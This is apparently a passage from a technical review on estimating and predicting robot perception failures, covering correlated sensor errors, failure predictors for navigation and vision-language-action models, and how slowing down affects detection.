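Judging an earlier estimate by a later one also requires the later one to be more accurate. Rabiee and Biswas assume this when they score software that tracks a robot's position by matching points between images. After the software has processed more images, they recompute where each point should have appeared and treat the difference from the original match as that match's error.

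The assumption can fail. *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (Sansoni and Tosetti, 2025) warns about false loop closures, where a robot mistakes a new place for one it has already visited and adjusts its map to fit. The robot can then become overconfident about a wrong position, and standard accuracy measures often don't reveal this. In a building with identical corridors, it could label correct matches as errors in hindsight. Rabiee and Biswas guarded against bad estimates by checking that the camera's motion agreed with a separate lidar-based estimate, so their hindsight labels also depended on a supervisory sensor.

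### Disagreement without a referee

If two sensors disagree about a door, at least one is wrong, but the robot cannot tell which if neither is clearly better. With three signals, it can estimate how reliable each one is without learning the truth about any particular case. Yang and colleagues did this with a latent-class model, which medical researchers use to evaluate diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists.

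The model assumes that in each second the lane markings are either readable or degraded, and that nobody directly observes which. The three signals (the car's display, the other system's confidence and hard steering by the driver) are each either on or off, so there are eight possible patterns. The patterns' frequencies must add up to one, so only seven are independent. There are seven unknowns: the share of degraded seconds, how often each signal is on in a degraded second, and how often each is off in a readable one. If the signals' errors are independent given the true state, the frequencies determine the unknowns.

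By this estimate, the markings were degraded in 13 percent of seconds, and the cars' displays reported only 47 percent of those. The figure was 79 percent for the one Honda model and about 45 percent for the Toyota and Hyundai models. The separate camera system had low confidence in 80 percent of the degraded seconds.

The calculation uses all seven frequencies, so none are left to test whether the errors are independent. The errors may well be correlated, because markings that are hard for one camera to see may also be hard for another. Shared errors would then make the estimated accuracy too high. When Yang and colleagues assumed half the largest possible correlation, their estimate for the displays fell from 47 to 39 percent.

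### The shared blind spot

A robot that checks one sensor against another records no error when both miss the same object. Suppose it passes 1,000 glass doors and the camera misses 40, a true miss rate of 4 percent. If the second sensor detects only 20 of the 40 missed doors, the log contains 20 misses and the recorded rate is 2 percent.

More driving makes the robot more confident in the wrong miss rate. After 10,000 doors, the 95 percent interval around the recorded rate runs from about 1.7 to 2.3 percent, far below the true 4 percent. If the robot learns of doors only through these two sensors, it does not count the doors that both miss as encounters, so its log for the first 1,000 doors shows 20 misses in 980.

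How much the record understates the problem depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If both sensors miss a share p of the doors and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss the same door is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If each sensor misses 4 percent of doors and their errors are independent, both miss the same door 1.6 times in 1,000, and the recorded miss rate is 3.8 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both miss the same door about 25 times in 1,000, and the recorded rate falls to 1.5 percent.

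A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for at least some image software. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of neural networks with different designs, each on a separate half of a dataset. The two networks' errors still had a correlation of 0.58 on handwritten letters and 0.65 on small photographs. The correlation was close to 1 for the images the networks were most confident about, so disagreement is least likely to expose confident mistakes.

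These were small networks on simple tasks, and a camera and an ultrasonic sensor should have less in common than two such networks. Gottschalk and colleagues found that giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to treat the errors as independent. They also calculated that proving two systems nearly independent takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly.

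The delivery robot's engineers could instead check its record against the building's floor plan, which shows every door. In a random sample of 500 door passes, they would expect to find 20 misses, about ten of them already in the log. They could then double the miss counts in later logs, since the log would contain about half of all misses. But with so few misses in the sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent, and it might be different in another building.

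### What a log without details can support

A log can record every failure without recording its type. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies this problem for a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger.

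Working out which of these happened can be difficult. If the monitor allowed the movement, engineers can often tell from the rest of the log whether that was right. If it intervened, the braking changed what happened next, so a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. The engineers then have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, including how other road users would have reacted, and their answer depends on the simulation.

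Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference, again with the least favourable prior. In their example, the engineers start out 90 percent confident that the monitor's total failure probability is at most 1.09 in 10 billion decisions. They want 95 percent confidence in an upper bound on that probability, and a longer record without failures lets them claim a smaller upper bound.

Until the first failure, there is no failure type to record, so the engineers need the same amount of evidence with either kind of log. Suppose the monitor then fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. To regain 95 percent confidence in the bound they had reached, the engineers need roughly 10 billion more correct decisions if the log omits the type, and about 10 trillion more if it records the type.

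Even that figure assumes that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. If the engineers must allow for the possibility that a good monitor never makes one of the two kinds of error, the confidence they can guarantee drops to zero at the first failure and never recovers.

A more detailed log can justify less confidence in a monitor. If the log records that a failure was a missed danger, a sceptic can suppose that a good monitor would almost never miss a danger and that nearly all its failures would be false alarms. A single miss is then strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the calculation omits this objection, and the result is too optimistic even though the method is meant to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to calculate the confidence for every combination of failure types that the log allows and use the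 lowest. For two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each.

The gap is this large because the engineers in the example claim a bound very close to their original target. The gap is much smaller at the delivery robot's scale. Suppose the robot's engineers are 90 percent confident that it misjudges at most 0.1 percent of doorways, and they want to claim that it misjudges at most 1 percent. They also assume that each kind of error happens at least once in 100,000 doorways. By the same method, with one error on record, they can make the claim after 696 doorways if the log omits the error's type, and after 847 if the log includes it.

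Salako and Muhammad assume in their model that the labels and counts are correct. If a log contains only half of the robot's misses, recording the type of each one will not correct the total. Anyone who bases a safety claim on a log therefore also has to show that the log is reasonably complete.

### Silent errors, near misses and task failures

A silent error is a failed detection with no visible consequences, such as when a robot fails to detect a glass door beside its path. In a near miss, the robot heads for a door it hasn't detected, but a short-range sensor stops it just short of the pane. If the robot hits the pane or gets stuck, the task may fail.

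The milder events are far more common, so the robot can measure their rate sooner. Suppose in 10,000 door encounters it fails to detect 200 doors and collides with four of them. The 95 percent interval is 1.7 to 2.3 percent for the miss rate and about 0.01 to 0.1 percent, a tenfold range, for the collision rate. If a software update doubles both rates, the robot would miss about 40 of the next 1,000 doors instead of 20, which its engineers would probably notice, but the expected number of collisions would rise only from 0.4 to 0.8.

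To work out the collision rate from the miss rate, the engineers also need to know how often a miss leads to a collision. Here, 4 of 200 misses did, or 2 percent, with an interval from about 0.5 to 5 percent. Slower driving should lower that share. A software update might raise it by reducing misses of distant doors but increasing misses of doors directly ahead, so that total errors fall while collisions rise.

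Rabiee and colleagues use both perception errors and navigation failures. Serious navigation failures are too rare to train a model that predicts them directly from images, so the researchers first train a model on errors in stereo depth, which are plentiful. A second model then learns from a small number of failures which patterns of error lead to which class of failure.

In Yang and colleagues' logs, silent errors often preceded a milder problem, unsteady lane position. Each hour of driving included 216 seconds of silent error, and the driver was not controlling the steering in about 48 of them. Over the next three seconds, the car's position in its lane varied about 60 percent more than when both systems saw the markings, after adjustment for speed, road curvature and car model. The car moved sideways by more than 50 centimetres in 46 percent of these cases, compared with 6 percent when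 both systems saw the markings.

Some of that movement may be measurement noise, because the lane position came from the same camera system that had low confidence at the time. But the difference was about as large on clear markings and in daylight, where the readings should be most reliable. The study did not measure how often such drift leads to a crash, so it does not give a crash rate for silent seconds.

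Near misses can also go unrecorded when all the sensors share a blind spot. If the robot passes five centimetres from a glass pane that none of its sensors detects, and nobody is watching, the robot will log an ordinary delivery.

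## Can an agent predict a failure before it has had one there?

A robot that relies on counts has to miss a door before it learns that its camera misses that door. Suppose the delivery robot passes 40 glass doors a day in a building that has 80, so it passes each door once every two days. To show with 95 percent confidence that the camera misses a particular door less than 10 percent of the time, the robot needs 29 passes without a miss, which takes about two months. If it pools all 80 doors, it has enough passes before the end of the first day, but the pooled figure does not distinguish a door with a wide metal frame from a frameless one. The door-by-door record is useless in another building because the doors are different.

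Introspective perception replaces the list of places with a learned model of appearances. The model runs alongside the perception software and predicts, from the sensor input, where the software's output is likely to be wrong. A robot that has learned in one building that stereo matching fails on blank white walls can expect the same failure in the next building before driving there.

### Early work on a drone

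According to *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016), introspection entered robotics with Morris's 2007 work on robots that map underground spaces. Most later researchers judged a perception system by its output, for example by a classifier's uncertainty about its answer. Daftry and colleagues instead predicted errors from the input image, as Zhang and colleagues had done for other vision software in 2014. They reasoned that software may be unable to find the right answer for an overexposed image, but another model can still recognise that the image is difficult.

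The test used a drone that flew through dense forest and estimated depth from a single forward camera. On the training flights, a stereo camera provided the reference. Each image's label was the share of candidate flight paths that the single-camera software had correctly sorted into safe and unsafe. A neural network was trained on 50,000 such images, using the still frames and the motion between them. If the network's failure score for a new image exceeded 0.5, the drone moved for three seconds without turning, to get a better view.

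With this predictor, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to step in. The predictor also picked out the worst depth estimates better than the depth software's own measure of uncertainty did. For the least reliable of three depth programs, that built-in measure did little better than chance.

### From suspicious patches to failed trips

Daftry and colleagues scored whole images, which is enough to determine when a drone should be careful. Planning a route requires predicting which part of the scene the agent may misperceive and what the error would lead to. Rabiee and colleagues used a separate learned model for each prediction.

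The first model takes 70-by-70-pixel patches from the left camera's 512-by-512 image and estimates the probability that the stereo program has the depth wrong in each one. It learns from labels from a depth camera. Patches with a probability above 0.5 go on to the second model, and the rest of the image is discarded.

The second model uses two networks to estimate the probability of each class of failure from the suspicious patches. One receives all the patches at their original positions on an otherwise blank image, so it can learn that a depth error straight ahead matters more than one near the ceiling. The other examines the patches one at a time to find a likely cause. The system averages the first network's output over several frames and tracks the likely causes found by the second from frame to frame. It predicts a failure only if both networks indicate the same class. The researchers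 trained both networks on suspicious patches from a fixed period before each recorded failure, labelled with that failure's class.

With this split, the robot learns mainly from plentiful depth errors and needs few real failures. Most of the image is also blanked out before it reaches the second model. A network trained directly on full images and a handful of collisions might learn to predict failure from the colour of the carpet in the corridor where they happened, but the second model can't, because the carpet has been blanked out.

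The planner keeps a probability for each class of failure on each segment of its map, all starting at a small prior ε. If the two models give a probability q for a class of failure during a trip along the segment, the planner updates its belief by the rule

new odds = old odds × [q / (1 − q)] ÷ [ε / (1 − ε)],

where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). The paper writes this with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. The division by the prior odds is there because q already includes the prior, which would otherwise count again on every trip.

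Suppose ε is 1 percent and the models predict a 70 percent probability that the robot will get stuck on the first trip. The planner's belief rises to 70 percent. In the earlier example, where the corridor takes 60 seconds, a recovery 600 and the detour 80, the expected time through the corridor becomes 480 seconds. The planner chooses the detour although the robot has never got stuck in the corridor.

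### Three tests and an ablation

Rabiee and colleagues compared their system with a planner that counts past failures on each segment, a method published by Lacerda, Parker and Hawes in 2014. Both planners started without any record of the test environment. A wheeled Husky robot ran the two real tests, one in a 60-square-metre maze and one on a whole building floor of over 400 square metres, where it drove more than 1.5 kilometres. The third test used a simulated car in a city. The failure counts below combine catastrophic failures with those a person could fix.

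| Test | Tasks | Completed, with prediction | Completed, with counting | Failures avoided, with prediction | Failures avoided, with counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Building floor | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 75 of 78 | 61 of 78 |

Prediction also saved time in the maze. On tasks that both planners completed, the predicting planner took 4 percent longer than an ideal planner that knew the true failure probabilities, and the counting planner took 22 percent longer. The two were almost equally fast on the building floor because, according to the published version, nothing there caused the minor failures that delay a robot without ending its task.

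The real-world tests are small. If the two planners were equally good and the tasks independent, all three incomplete tasks in the maze would be the counting planner's by chance about one time in nine, and all four on the building floor about one time in 19. The simulated result is much harder to attribute to chance. The tests also cover the period when counting is weakest, since a counting planner has to fail at each hazard before it can avoid it. If the robot worked in the same building for years, it would go through these initial failures only once, and the gap between the planners should shrink.

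The predictor was less accurate than the completion rates suggest. When the simulated car drove each segment of the test city 50 times, the system correctly predicted each type of failure a little more than 70 percent of the time. Most errors involved hazards that looked very different from those in the training data.

In an ablation, which removes part of a system to see what that part contributes, Rabiee and colleagues trained a single network on the same simulated data to predict failures directly from full images. It did about as well as the original system on new trips through the training city, but much worse in the new city. This fits the argument for splitting the task. However, the single network also lacked the tracking and the agreement check, and its design dates from 2012, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the patches.

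### Problems with the update

The update rule treats every trip as independent evidence. With a prior of 1 percent, suppose the models predict a failure with 70 percent probability on two trips. The odds of 70 percent are 7/3 and the prior odds are 1/99, so the new odds are

(7/3) × (7/3) × 99 = 539,

or a probability of 99.8 percent. But both trips showed the same pane to the same camera and the same networks, and whatever misled the networks on the first trip would probably mislead them on the second. If the second prediction merely repeats the first, the belief should stay at 70 percent. Weak evidence accumulates in the same way. Ten trips with a predicted probability of only 2 percent each would raise the belief from 1 to 92 percent.

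The rule also estimates something slightly different from what the planner needs. It suits a fixed yes-or-no fact, such as whether this is a corridor where the robot fails, but the planner uses the result as the share of trips that fail. If low sun causes a failure on three trips in ten, the belief will tend to drift towards 0 or 100 percent rather than settle at 30 as evidence comes in. If the agent instead counted failures, starting from a prior of 1 percent with the weight of 100 trips, two real failures on the first two trips would raise the estimate only to 3/102, or 2.9 percent.

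Overconfidence does no harm when the detour is short, because the planner avoids the corridor even at 70 percent. It matters when the detour takes 500 seconds. At 70 percent, the corridor has an expected time of 480 seconds and is the better choice, but at 99.8 percent the planner estimates 659 seconds and takes the detour.

A more serious problem is that a clear view of the corridor cannot lower the planner's belief in a failure there. The published system uses the models' output only if the probability of some failure class exceeds a threshold ε, a symbol the paper also uses for the prior. Under the update rule, a prediction above the prior raises the odds of that failure, and one below it lowers them. But the system discards the output when no class exceeds the threshold, so the output can lower the belief in one class only on a trip when another class exceeds it.

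Human signals do not help either, because they report only failures, never uneventful trips. They can even raise the estimate for a type of failure that was not reported. If the designers set the constant for a reported failure to 0.9, the formula divides the remaining 0.1 equally between the two other classes. A first report that the robot got stuck then raises the estimated probability of a collision from 1 to 5 percent.

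Flagging one class can also change the belief about another. If the models flag a collision and find no patch that suggests getting stuck, they give getting stuck a probability of exactly zero. Taken literally, the rule then sets the belief about getting stuck to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. A working program has to avoid this, perhaps by updating only the flagged class, but the paper does not describe how.

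So a single false alarm could close a safe corridor for as long as the robot keeps its map. Suppose the models raise a false alarm on one trip in 50. After 50 trips along each safe corridor, they would have flagged about 64 percent of those corridors at least once. The experiments were too short to reveal this problem, and the hazards in them did not move.

Engineers could fix most of this by taking low predictions into account and by using the prediction as a prior for ordinary counting. If they give a 70 percent prediction the weight of ten trips, the prior is Beta(7, 3), and 20 trips without a failure lower the estimate to 7/30, or 23 percent. The robot would have to make those trips, perhaps slowly or under supervision, through a corridor that its planner would otherwise avoid.

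### Looking for the unfamiliar

Rabiee and colleagues' models learn from recorded errors. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, need no record of errors in the new environment, because their method estimates how familiar each part of a scene is. Their perception model sorts images of terrain into classes such as smooth ground or crater edge. They define its competency on an image as the probability that its answer is right, and calculate a lower bound:

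competency ≥ P(right answer, if the image is familiar) × P(the image is familiar).

The score is the classifier's own confidence multiplied by the probability that the image is familiar. That probability is based on how well a second network can compress the image and rebuild it. The second network was trained on the classifier's training images, so it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the classifier is 95 percent confident but the image has only a 20 percent chance of being familiar, the score is 0.19.

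To score each region, the software divides the image into segments, hides one at a time, and has a network fill the gap from its surroundings. A large difference between the filled-in segment and the real one marks the region as unfamiliar. The planner then generates 128 possible paths over the next six seconds, lays them over the image, and drops any that cross a region with a score below 0.8. It picks the best remaining path. If none remain, the vehicle backs up and turns away.

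Pohland and Tomlin tested this in a simulated lunar landscape with astronauts, ladders and a habitat that the perception model had never seen. Each version of the planner attempted each of five routes ten times. A vehicle could still reach its goal after a collision.

| Scores the planner used | Reached the goal in time | Ran out of time | Collided at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 38% | 70% |
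| Whole image only | 10% | 90% | 4% |
| Regions only | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Both | 100% | 0% | 4% |

With only a score for the whole image, the vehicle rarely hit anything but rarely arrived, because it backed away whenever something strange was in view. When it knew where the strange object was, it could drive around it. The differences between the last two rows are small, as 4 percent of 50 attempts is two collisions. Some collisions happened because the vehicle had a narrow view and no memory of obstacles that had left it, and others because the competency scores were wrong.

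The scores were much better at recognising unfamiliar images than at catching mistakes on familiar ones. When set to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar images, the whole-image score wrongly flagged 8 percent of the images that the classifier got right. When set to catch 95 percent of the classifier's mistakes on familiar kinds of image, it wrongly flagged 59 percent. An ensemble, which compares the answers of several separately trained networks, wrongly flagged only 28 percent when catching the same share of mistakes.

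The delivery robot's stereo matching will fail on a blank wall even if blank walls are the most familiar sight in its training data, and a new poster may be unfamiliar but cause no problems. The robot therefore needs an error predictor for the wall, and a familiarity check for obstacles that nobody thought to include in the training data.

### Robots that learn their whole behaviour

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a single large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements. These robots have no separate stereo program or planner whose errors another model could learn. Researchers have built many failure predictors for vision-language-action models since 2025, mostly for robot arms. The best ones give useful early warnings and meet their stated error rates on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks accuracy drops sharply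 and they often fail to meet those rates.

Accuracy and calibration are separate qualities. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the runs to which it gives a 70 percent chance of success do succeed. If half of all runs succeed, a predictor that always answers "50 percent" is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell which runs will succeed. The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, and the predictor that always answers "50 percent" scores 0.25.

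*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) tested failure predictors on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, each with 30 successful and 30 failed runs. On tasks outside the training data, one version of SAFE, a leading predictor from 2025, had an error score of 0.288, which is worse than always answering "50 percent". The paper reduced the error to 0.215 by training each prediction during a run to match the next one, and only the last to match the final outcome, instead of training every prediction on the final outcome. The retrained predictor also rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one 68 percent of the time, up from 57 percent, where chance is 50 percent.

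The robot model's confidence in its next movement was of little use without further training. In simulation and on real robots, simple averages and maximums of that confidence ranked unfamiliar runs correctly only 40 to 63 percent of the time. A robot can be unsure about a movement that doesn't matter, such as whether to open an empty gripper on the way to an object. A small network trained with the new method on the model's confidence over the course of a run ranked unfamiliar runs correctly 57 to 83 percent of the time.

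A warning also has to come early enough to act on. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor, Sentinel, that detects failures as they occur but does not try to predict them. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, count a detection only if it comes by the time the failure becomes apparent. Their predictor is a small network that reads the robot model's internal activity. For failed runs, they trained it only on the part before the failure, so that it would learn the signs of a coming failure rather than the visible result, such as a dropped bowl.

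The early-detection score covers all alarm settings that give false alarms on up to 40 percent of successful runs. A perfect detector scores 100, and one that raises alarms at random scores about 20 at most. In simulation, the predictor scored 67.8 on familiar tasks and 39.0 on tasks that required a new skill. On a real robot, it scored 47.6 on familiar tasks and 25.8 on new-skill tasks, which is not far above chance. An AI model, Gemini, labelled the moments of failure from video, so these scores also depend on the accuracy of its labels.

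Most earlier detectors set their alarm threshold to keep false alarms within a chosen share of successful runs. Podolinsky and colleagues also set a minimum for the share of failures detected in time. Their method either finds a threshold that meets both targets with 90 percent confidence or reports that it cannot. It gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the target. When it gave one, both targets held every time on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86 percent of cases, compared with at most 21 percent for older methods.

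Setting both targets also makes it possible to say what an alarm means. If failures occur on a share π of runs, the detector catches at least a share β of them, and false alarms occur on at most a share α of successful runs, then the probability that an alarm is real is at least

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

In their tests this bound was between 58 and 71 percent. It would be much lower for the delivery robot because its failures are rarer. With failures on 2 percent of door approaches, 80 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms, the formula gives 14 percent, so about six alarms in seven could be false. It is practical for such a robot to slow down at every alarm, but not to call a person each time.

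In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to gain time by predicting what a proposed movement will lead to before the robot makes it. They combine that prediction with an estimate of the risk in the current view. A delivery robot using this approach would judge "drive two metres ahead" separately from "turn left" in front of the same suspected pane.

### When the predictor is wrong

The main objection to all of these methods is that the failure predictor is itself a perception component. It learns from examples, so it should fail on inputs unlike them, which is where the robot most needs a warning. The results above support this. Rabiee and colleagues' system mostly missed unfamiliar-looking hazards, and Podolinsky and colleagues' detection scores fell by almost half on new tasks. The predictor also often shares the main system's sensor. If a clean pane of glass leaves no trace in the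 camera image, no model can detect the pane from that image, though it might learn to recognise a door handle that seems to hang in the air.

One response is to train the predictor on more varied examples. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) varied the conditions of their robot's runs by adding distracting objects and rewording instructions. They used the altered runs both to train the SAFE predictor and to set its alarm threshold. The predictor then separated failed from successful runs better in all four combinations of robot model and setting, two in simulation and two on a real arm.

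The improvement did not always make the predictor useful. The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right. For one of the two models on the real arm, the altered runs raised it from 0.41 to 0.54, but predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73. Rajaprakash and colleagues also acknowledge that performance may still drop under changes they did not include, and that their method does not restore the formal guarantee on false alarms.

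Another approach is to learn only what normal operation looks like and treat everything else as suspect. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does this for robot arms, without any examples of failure. It checks how far the robot model's internal activity is from normal, and whether successive movement plans contradict each other. For mobile robots, *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) retrains the navigation network to keep only the information it needs to steer, in a form where normal images cluster together. An image far from the cluster triggers an alarm. The software then traces which part of the image caused the alarm, and the robot turns away, backs up or, after several failed attempts, asks for help.

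Wang and colleagues tested two navigation networks on a four-legged Spot robot, with 20 trials for each type of failure, such as a blacked-out camera, a dead end or a person stepping in front. The robot detected 90 to 100 percent of the failures and responded correctly in 70 to 100 percent of trials. It also completed a 300-metre route through a cluttered plaza and a park without help. After detecting a sudden close obstacle, the robot recovered in 17 of 18 cases when it used the problem's location to choose its response, and in 11 of 18 when it chose at random.

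Familiarity checks can fail too. Wang and colleagues found that detectors based on rebuilding the image do poorly on blocked paths with few visual features. A plain closed door, for example, is easy to rebuild, so it looks normal. This is a problem for the delivery robot because its stereo program also fails on plain surfaces. Wang and colleagues' own detector sometimes raised the alarm too early at ordinary chairs and tables.

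A predictor can also be useful without being reliable everywhere. If the camera misses 2 percent of glass doors and the predictor warns of 70 percent of those misses, the robot misses 0.6 percent of doors without warning. If the predictor warns of only 35 percent of misses in a new building, that figure rises to 1.3 percent, which is still better than 2 percent but dangerous if the robot plans as if it were 0.6 percent.

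The engineers can guard against this by treating the predictor as a sub-competency and counting its failures too. In the new building, they would record each miss that another sensor or a person reveals and check whether the predictor had warned of it. This is slow, because at a miss rate of 2 percent the robot needs about 1,000 doors to collect 20 misses. If the predictor warned of 14 of them, its true success rate could be from about 46 to 88 percent. But the engineers need only one such figure for the whole building, whereas a planner that counts by location needs a separate record for every door.

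## Why does going slower improve perception, and when does it not?

When the robot's failure predictor flags a suspected glass door, the simplest response is to slow down. A slower robot needs less distance to stop, and a collision does less damage if detection fails, whatever the camera sees. Slowing down also lets the camera take more and sharper frames before the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision, and gives the robot time to run a slower, more accurate model. These improvements to perception help only if the camera can detect the object at all.

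### Stopping distance and usable frames

A vehicle at speed v that takes t seconds to respond and then brakes at a constant rate b stops within

d = v × t + v² / (2b).

If the delivery robot responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 1 metre to stop from 1 m/s and 0.375 metres to stop from 0.5 m/s. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) derives a stricter rule that also includes the robot's maximum acceleration and the time between its control decisions, because the robot may still be speeding up when an obstacle appears.

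The stopping distance has to be shorter than the distance at which the perception system always detects an obstacle. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) sets out this condition for aircraft. A camera has no such distance for glass, because it detects the pane in some frames and not in others, so the chance of detecting it at least once depends on the number of frames.

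Suppose a car's camera can first see an object 40 metres ahead, the car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², and the software processes 10 frames a second. At 15 m/s the car needs 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres to stop, so the software must detect the object during the first 10 metres of the approach. Those 10 metres take 0.67 seconds, which gives about 6 usable frames. If the software detects the object in 30 percent of frames, independently each time, the probability that it misses the object in all n usable frames is 0.7ⁿ.

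| Speed | Stopping distance | Distance left for detection | Usable frames | Probability of missing the object in all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 10 m | 6 | 12% |
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 25 m | 25 | 0.013% |
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 35 m | 70 | about 1 in 70 billion |

Above 17.7 m/s, the car would hit the object even if the software detected it in the first frame.

*How Does Perception Affect Safety* (Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi, 2023) introduced this frame-count model for a robot arm that works beside a person. The arm keeps moving until its camera system detects the person's hand. The model gives the collision probability as (1 − recall)^m, where recall is the share of frames in which the detector finds the hand, and m is the number of frames it can process before the arm has used up its safe travel distance. Processing time per frame determines how many frames fit into that distance,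 and response time shortens the distance.

Inaccurate detections shorten it too. For a hand with a 10-centimetre radius, if the detector's box and the true box share half of the total area they cover, the formula allows for the hand being up to 2.6 centimetres closer than it appears.

Zhang and colleagues then sped up a detector by having it examine only the part of the image around the object's last position. This cut the total time per frame by up to 27 percent. For one model, it also cut the calculated collision probability in dangerous situations by 11 percent. They measured speed and accuracy on recorded videos, without a robot arm, and put the results into the formula, so the 11 percent depends on the assumption that frames are independent.

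Assuming a fixed detection rate of 30 percent may understate what the car gains by slowing down. At 15 m/s, all the usable frames show the object from 30 to 40 metres away. At 5 m/s, the usable frames continue until the object is 5 metres away, where it looks eight times as large as it did at 40 metres. Detection often improves at close range. The football-playing humanoid in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) detected the ball 90 percent of the time up to 7 metres away, and less often beyond that.

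On the other hand, each additional frame improves perception less than the one before. Henning, Buchholz and Dietmayer (2023), in *The Impact of Frame-Dropping on Performance and Energy Consumption for Multi-Object Tracking*, processed only some of the laser scans from recorded drives and scored, out of 100, how well four detectors kept track of other cars. The detectors scored 43 to 46 with a tenth of the scans, 57 to 63 with a quarter, 67 to 73 with half, and 72 to 78 with all of them. A car that halves its speed gets twice as many scans per metre, so its tracking should likewise improve a lot if it had very few scans to begin with, and only a little if it already had plenty.

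### Sharper images

A camera collects light over a short exposure for each frame, and anything that moves across the image during the exposure is smeared. Suppose the delivery robot's camera needs a 20-millisecond exposure in a dim corridor and has a focal length of 600 pixels. At 1 m/s the robot moves 2 centimetres during the exposure, which smears a door frame 2 metres to its side across 6 pixels. At half speed the smear is 3 pixels. Turning at 57 degrees a second smears everything in view across about 12 pixels, however far away it is, so a robot that slows down on straights but still turns quickly will keep taking blurred pictures in the turns.

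A shorter exposure also reduces blur, but it lets in less light and makes the image noisier. *Quanta Perception as Probabilistic Events* (2026) describes software that eases this trade-off by adapting the way it adds up incoming light to the motion. The software could read QR codes at over 150 frames a second. A robot with an ordinary camera can get a similar benefit by halving its speed, which lets it double the exposure without increasing the blur.

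A walking robot also shakes, which adds to the blur. In tests of *LOVON* (2025), a navigation system for legged robots, robots moved towards a backpack, a chair and a person at 0.3 to 0.7 m/s. The target was always in view, but the detector missed it in many frames. The system therefore measures each frame's sharpness and replaces blurred frames with the last sharp one. With this filter, a robot found a backpack 6 metres away after 33 seconds of searching instead of 83. The filter keeps bad frames from misleading the robot, but a repeated frame contains no new information, so the robot gets no more chances to detect a difficult object.

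### Time for the computer to answer

A vehicle keeps moving while its software processes an image, so it acts on an old image. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models by having them steer a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones at up to 3.5 m/s. In one development run, the car moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning, and the control software then rejected a valid turn because the car's steering no longer matched the start of the planned path. Acting on old images remained a common cause of failure in the final test. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, taking 4 minutes and 44 seconds to reach the finish zone at an average of less than half a metre per second.

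Faster software reduces the need to slow down. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cut the response time of a large driving model from 717 to 151 milliseconds with little loss of accuracy. At 15 m/s, a car would travel 10.8 metres during the longer delay and 2.3 metres during the shorter one. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) instead splits the work between a large model, which interprets the scene and the instructions at a slower rate, and a small one, which uses the newest frame to choose a path 20 times a second. The vehicle can then react quickly to whatever the small model can recognise, but it still reacts more slowly to objects that only the large model recognises.

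Cutting latency is worthwhile only if latency takes up much of the available time. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, use a formula for a drone that dodges an obstacle instead of braking. If the drone detects obstacles at range R, responds after t seconds and has to move sideways by w with acceleration a, its maximum speed is

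v = R / (t + 2√(w/a)).

A drone that detects obstacles 2 metres away, and dodges them by moving 0.8 metres sideways with an acceleration of 10 m/s², can fly at up to 3.38 m/s if its camera has a latency of 26 milliseconds. Cutting the latency to 7 milliseconds raises that only to 3.49 m/s, because the dodge itself takes 0.57 seconds. Doubling the detection range doubles the maximum speed. Latency becomes the main limit on speed when a model takes several seconds to answer, as *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) shows in its analysis of robot speed, discussed below.

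Slowing down also gives little protection against moving obstacles. A second formula from Mandaokar and Rinner subtracts the obstacle's speed from the drone's speed limit. With a detection range of 8 metres and the same acceleration, the drone can dodge obstacles that close in at up to about 17 m/s. If a ball flies towards it at 10 m/s, the drone can fly at up to about 7 m/s. At 20 m/s, the drone is not guaranteed to dodge the ball even while hovering.

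### Errors that more frames do not fix

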